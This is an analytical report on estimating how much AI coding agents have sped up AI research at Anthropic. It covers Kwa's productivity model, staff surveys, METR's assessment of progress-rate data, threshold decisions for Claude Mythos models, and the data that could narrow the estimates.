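AI may write longer code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who worked both with and without access to AI added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they had access. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold rise in code per person shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in research to 2.1-fold, or 1.8 to 2.1 with high-stakes code included. However, code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, so longer code probably doesn't explain much of it.

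Some of the code may also have little value. Staff at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. These are Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them easy. Suppose three of every eight units of code come from such tasks, and each is worth a tenth of a normal unit. The eight units are then worth 5.3 normal units, and research output rises 2.3-fold. If the code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, output rises only 1.7-fold.

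People may also code because they enjoy it, whereas the model assumes that they divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. Suppose researchers should still spend half their time coding but now spend 70%, because directing agents is fun. They merge eight times as much code, but their other work falls to 0.3/0.5 = 60% of what it was. Research output then grows by a factor of (8 × 0.6)^0.5 = 2.2, rather than the 2.83 it would reach if they merged the same amount of code in half their time.

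Kwa thinks the true gain from coding agents is probably above 2, and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. Help with the rest of the work would raise the gain. If AI also made people 1.3 times as productive at everything except coding, a gain of 2.83 would become 3.22.

Anthropic has some evidence on whether AI helps with research judgement. Its staff picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and had another Claude model judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion won 64% of the time in April 2026. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A researcher doesn't know in advance which kind of moment it is, so the 64% alone makes the models look more useful than they would be in practice.

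Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure than Kwa did. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The question was about old tasks, where uplift is normally a lower bound on the gain in value. If the fourfold figure were accurate, Kwa's estimate would be much too low. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had earlier judged another Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI fully automates it.

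### From research output to the pace of progress

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described the company's acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace. This and Kwa's 2.83-fold gain can both be true, because Kwa's figure is research output per person, while Anthropic's statement is about progress in AI, which also needs computing power for experiments and training. Researchers who have ideas three times as fast may still have to wait to test them if they have the same number of chips.

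To convert one into the other, Kwa uses a formula suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of progress = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

Computing power doesn't count towards the threshold, so the second factor is 1 and the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77. Doubling the pace would require output per person to rise 3.5-fold. The table applies the conversion to several versions of the simple model.

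| Assumption | Research output per person | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of time on coding before AI | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| The same, but the code is 1.83 times too long | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| 30% of time on coding before AI | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 60% of time on coding before AI | 3.48 | 1.99 |

Raising the assumed coding share from 50% to 60% brings the estimate to the threshold. The exponent of 0.55 is also uncertain. With that exponent, a fourfold gain in labour would speed up progress by a factor of 2.1. For the same gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess of 1.75, below the threshold.

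Leaving out computing power also means that progress could become much faster than the threshold suggests. In Kwa's example, computing power grows eightfold over two years while output per person rises 3.5-fold. AI progress would then be about five times as fast, although the speedup due to AI labour would have only just reached a factor of two.

### Measuring progress directly

Anthropic and METR have also tried to measure progress itself, which avoids guessing what code is worth. Both used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model, but they reached different conclusions.

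In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the rate of progress. It interpreted Claude Mythos Preview's high score as a one-off jump, after which progress returned to its earlier rate. But it was less confident in this assessment than before, because its models had saturated its most concrete tests and it saw early signs of possible acceleration. Its indicators also lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent change.

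METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out two months later. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

- Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
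- Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.
- METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Taken literally, the last guess means that AI accounts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.7. That is close to Kwa's 1.77, but both figures are so uncertain that the match may be a coincidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

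With only a few scores, it is hard to tell a one-off jump from a lasting change in pace. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusual model adds another 10. The index rises twice as fast that year, but whether the faster pace lasts won't be clear until the next year. Anthropic's scores for three later models, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 159.5, 160.7 and 162.0, but each has a confidence interval about 10 points wide, so they can't settle whether a change in pace lasted.

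The disagreement matters because the estimates are so close to 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher value plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

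In November, Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes this decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's figure of 1.9. The objection has some merit because Anthropic's rule counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. But AI accounts for only part of the 1.9, so the figure doesn't clearly meet the rule either. METR (2026) considers it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, which concerns the other way to reach the threshold.

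### Task lists for AI research

A list of what AI researchers do could show which parts of their work AI speeds up. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) finds O\*NET too coarse for this. The closest occupation is computer and information research scientists, and the first of its 15 tasks is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Nearly everything an AI researcher does fits that description, so an evaluator couldn't use it to record that AI now writes the code for an experiment while a person still decides which experiment to run.

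Epoch AI therefore used published work and brainstorming to draw up a list of more than 60 tasks in six categories. One group, for example, covers watching training runs and fixing problems as they appear. The researchers split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They then rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. They call these ratings quite subjective.

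A finer list can still go out of date. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo on a project's main findings, which AI systems might not need to do if they can share results in other ways. If AI systems start doing research in ways that don't resemble human research at all, the ratings could stay low on tasks that no longer matter.

Anthropic's test CoBench has a similar limit. It gives a model a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The problems are real, but they date from before the newest models changed what engineers work on. CoBench also tests only diagnosis, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can choose a research direction.

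### What the Codex repository adds

To estimate how long each change in OpenAI's Codex repository would have taken unaided, Epoch AI used AI models instructed to judge the change's difficulty, not just its length. A mechanical change to 500 lines can take less time than 60 lines of subtle logic, which can take a day. Longer code for the same function should therefore inflate these estimates less than it inflates Anthropic's line count.

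The share of working days with more than 24 hours of estimated unaided work rose unevenly from 2% to 8%. The 2% represents only about two of 101 working days. The share was around 1% in the second half of 2025, then 5% and 8% in the first two quarters of 2026. Code output at Anthropic rose fastest at about the same time, which suggests that the change wasn't limited to one company.

The estimates are only an upper bound on the time saved, since the engineers would have built less without AI, and they cover only engineering on one product. They therefore don't show how much faster research became. Epoch AI divided each change's hours evenly over the days people worked on it, and a different division would move some days across the 24-hour line.

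### Data that would narrow the range

Anthropic could reduce much of this uncertainty with records that it may already have.

Data on how researchers divide their time would help most with Kwa's model. Old calendars or a survey could show whether researchers spent 30% or 60% of their time coding before AI, which determines whether the simple model gives 1.4 or 2.0 for the pace of progress. The share they spend coding now would help show how well code substitutes for other work, but it wouldn't be enough alone, because researchers might spend 83% of their time coding either because code is a good substitute or because they like coding.

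To find out how valuable the code is, Anthropic could take a random sample of 200 merged changes and ask engineers who didn't write them whether the team would have made each change by hand and whether anyone still used it three months later. If the answer to both questions is no for half of the changes, the eightfold figure should be reduced substantially.

The third kind of data is outcomes per unit of computing power, such as the computing power the company needs, measured each quarter, to train a model to the same level of ability. This would include the benefit of better ideas as well as faster coding, and exclude gains from buying more chips. In the policy's example, the requirement normally falls to a third in a year, but would fall to a twenty-seventh if progress doubled while computing power grew as usual. The measure wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from AI. Anthropic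 could estimate that by giving a new model to some research teams a few weeks before others, but the difference between them would probably be too small because the teams share code and ideas.

Outsiders can't currently do these calculations. METR reports that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Publishing the share of time researchers spend coding, or the share of merged code still in use after three months, would probably help competitors little.
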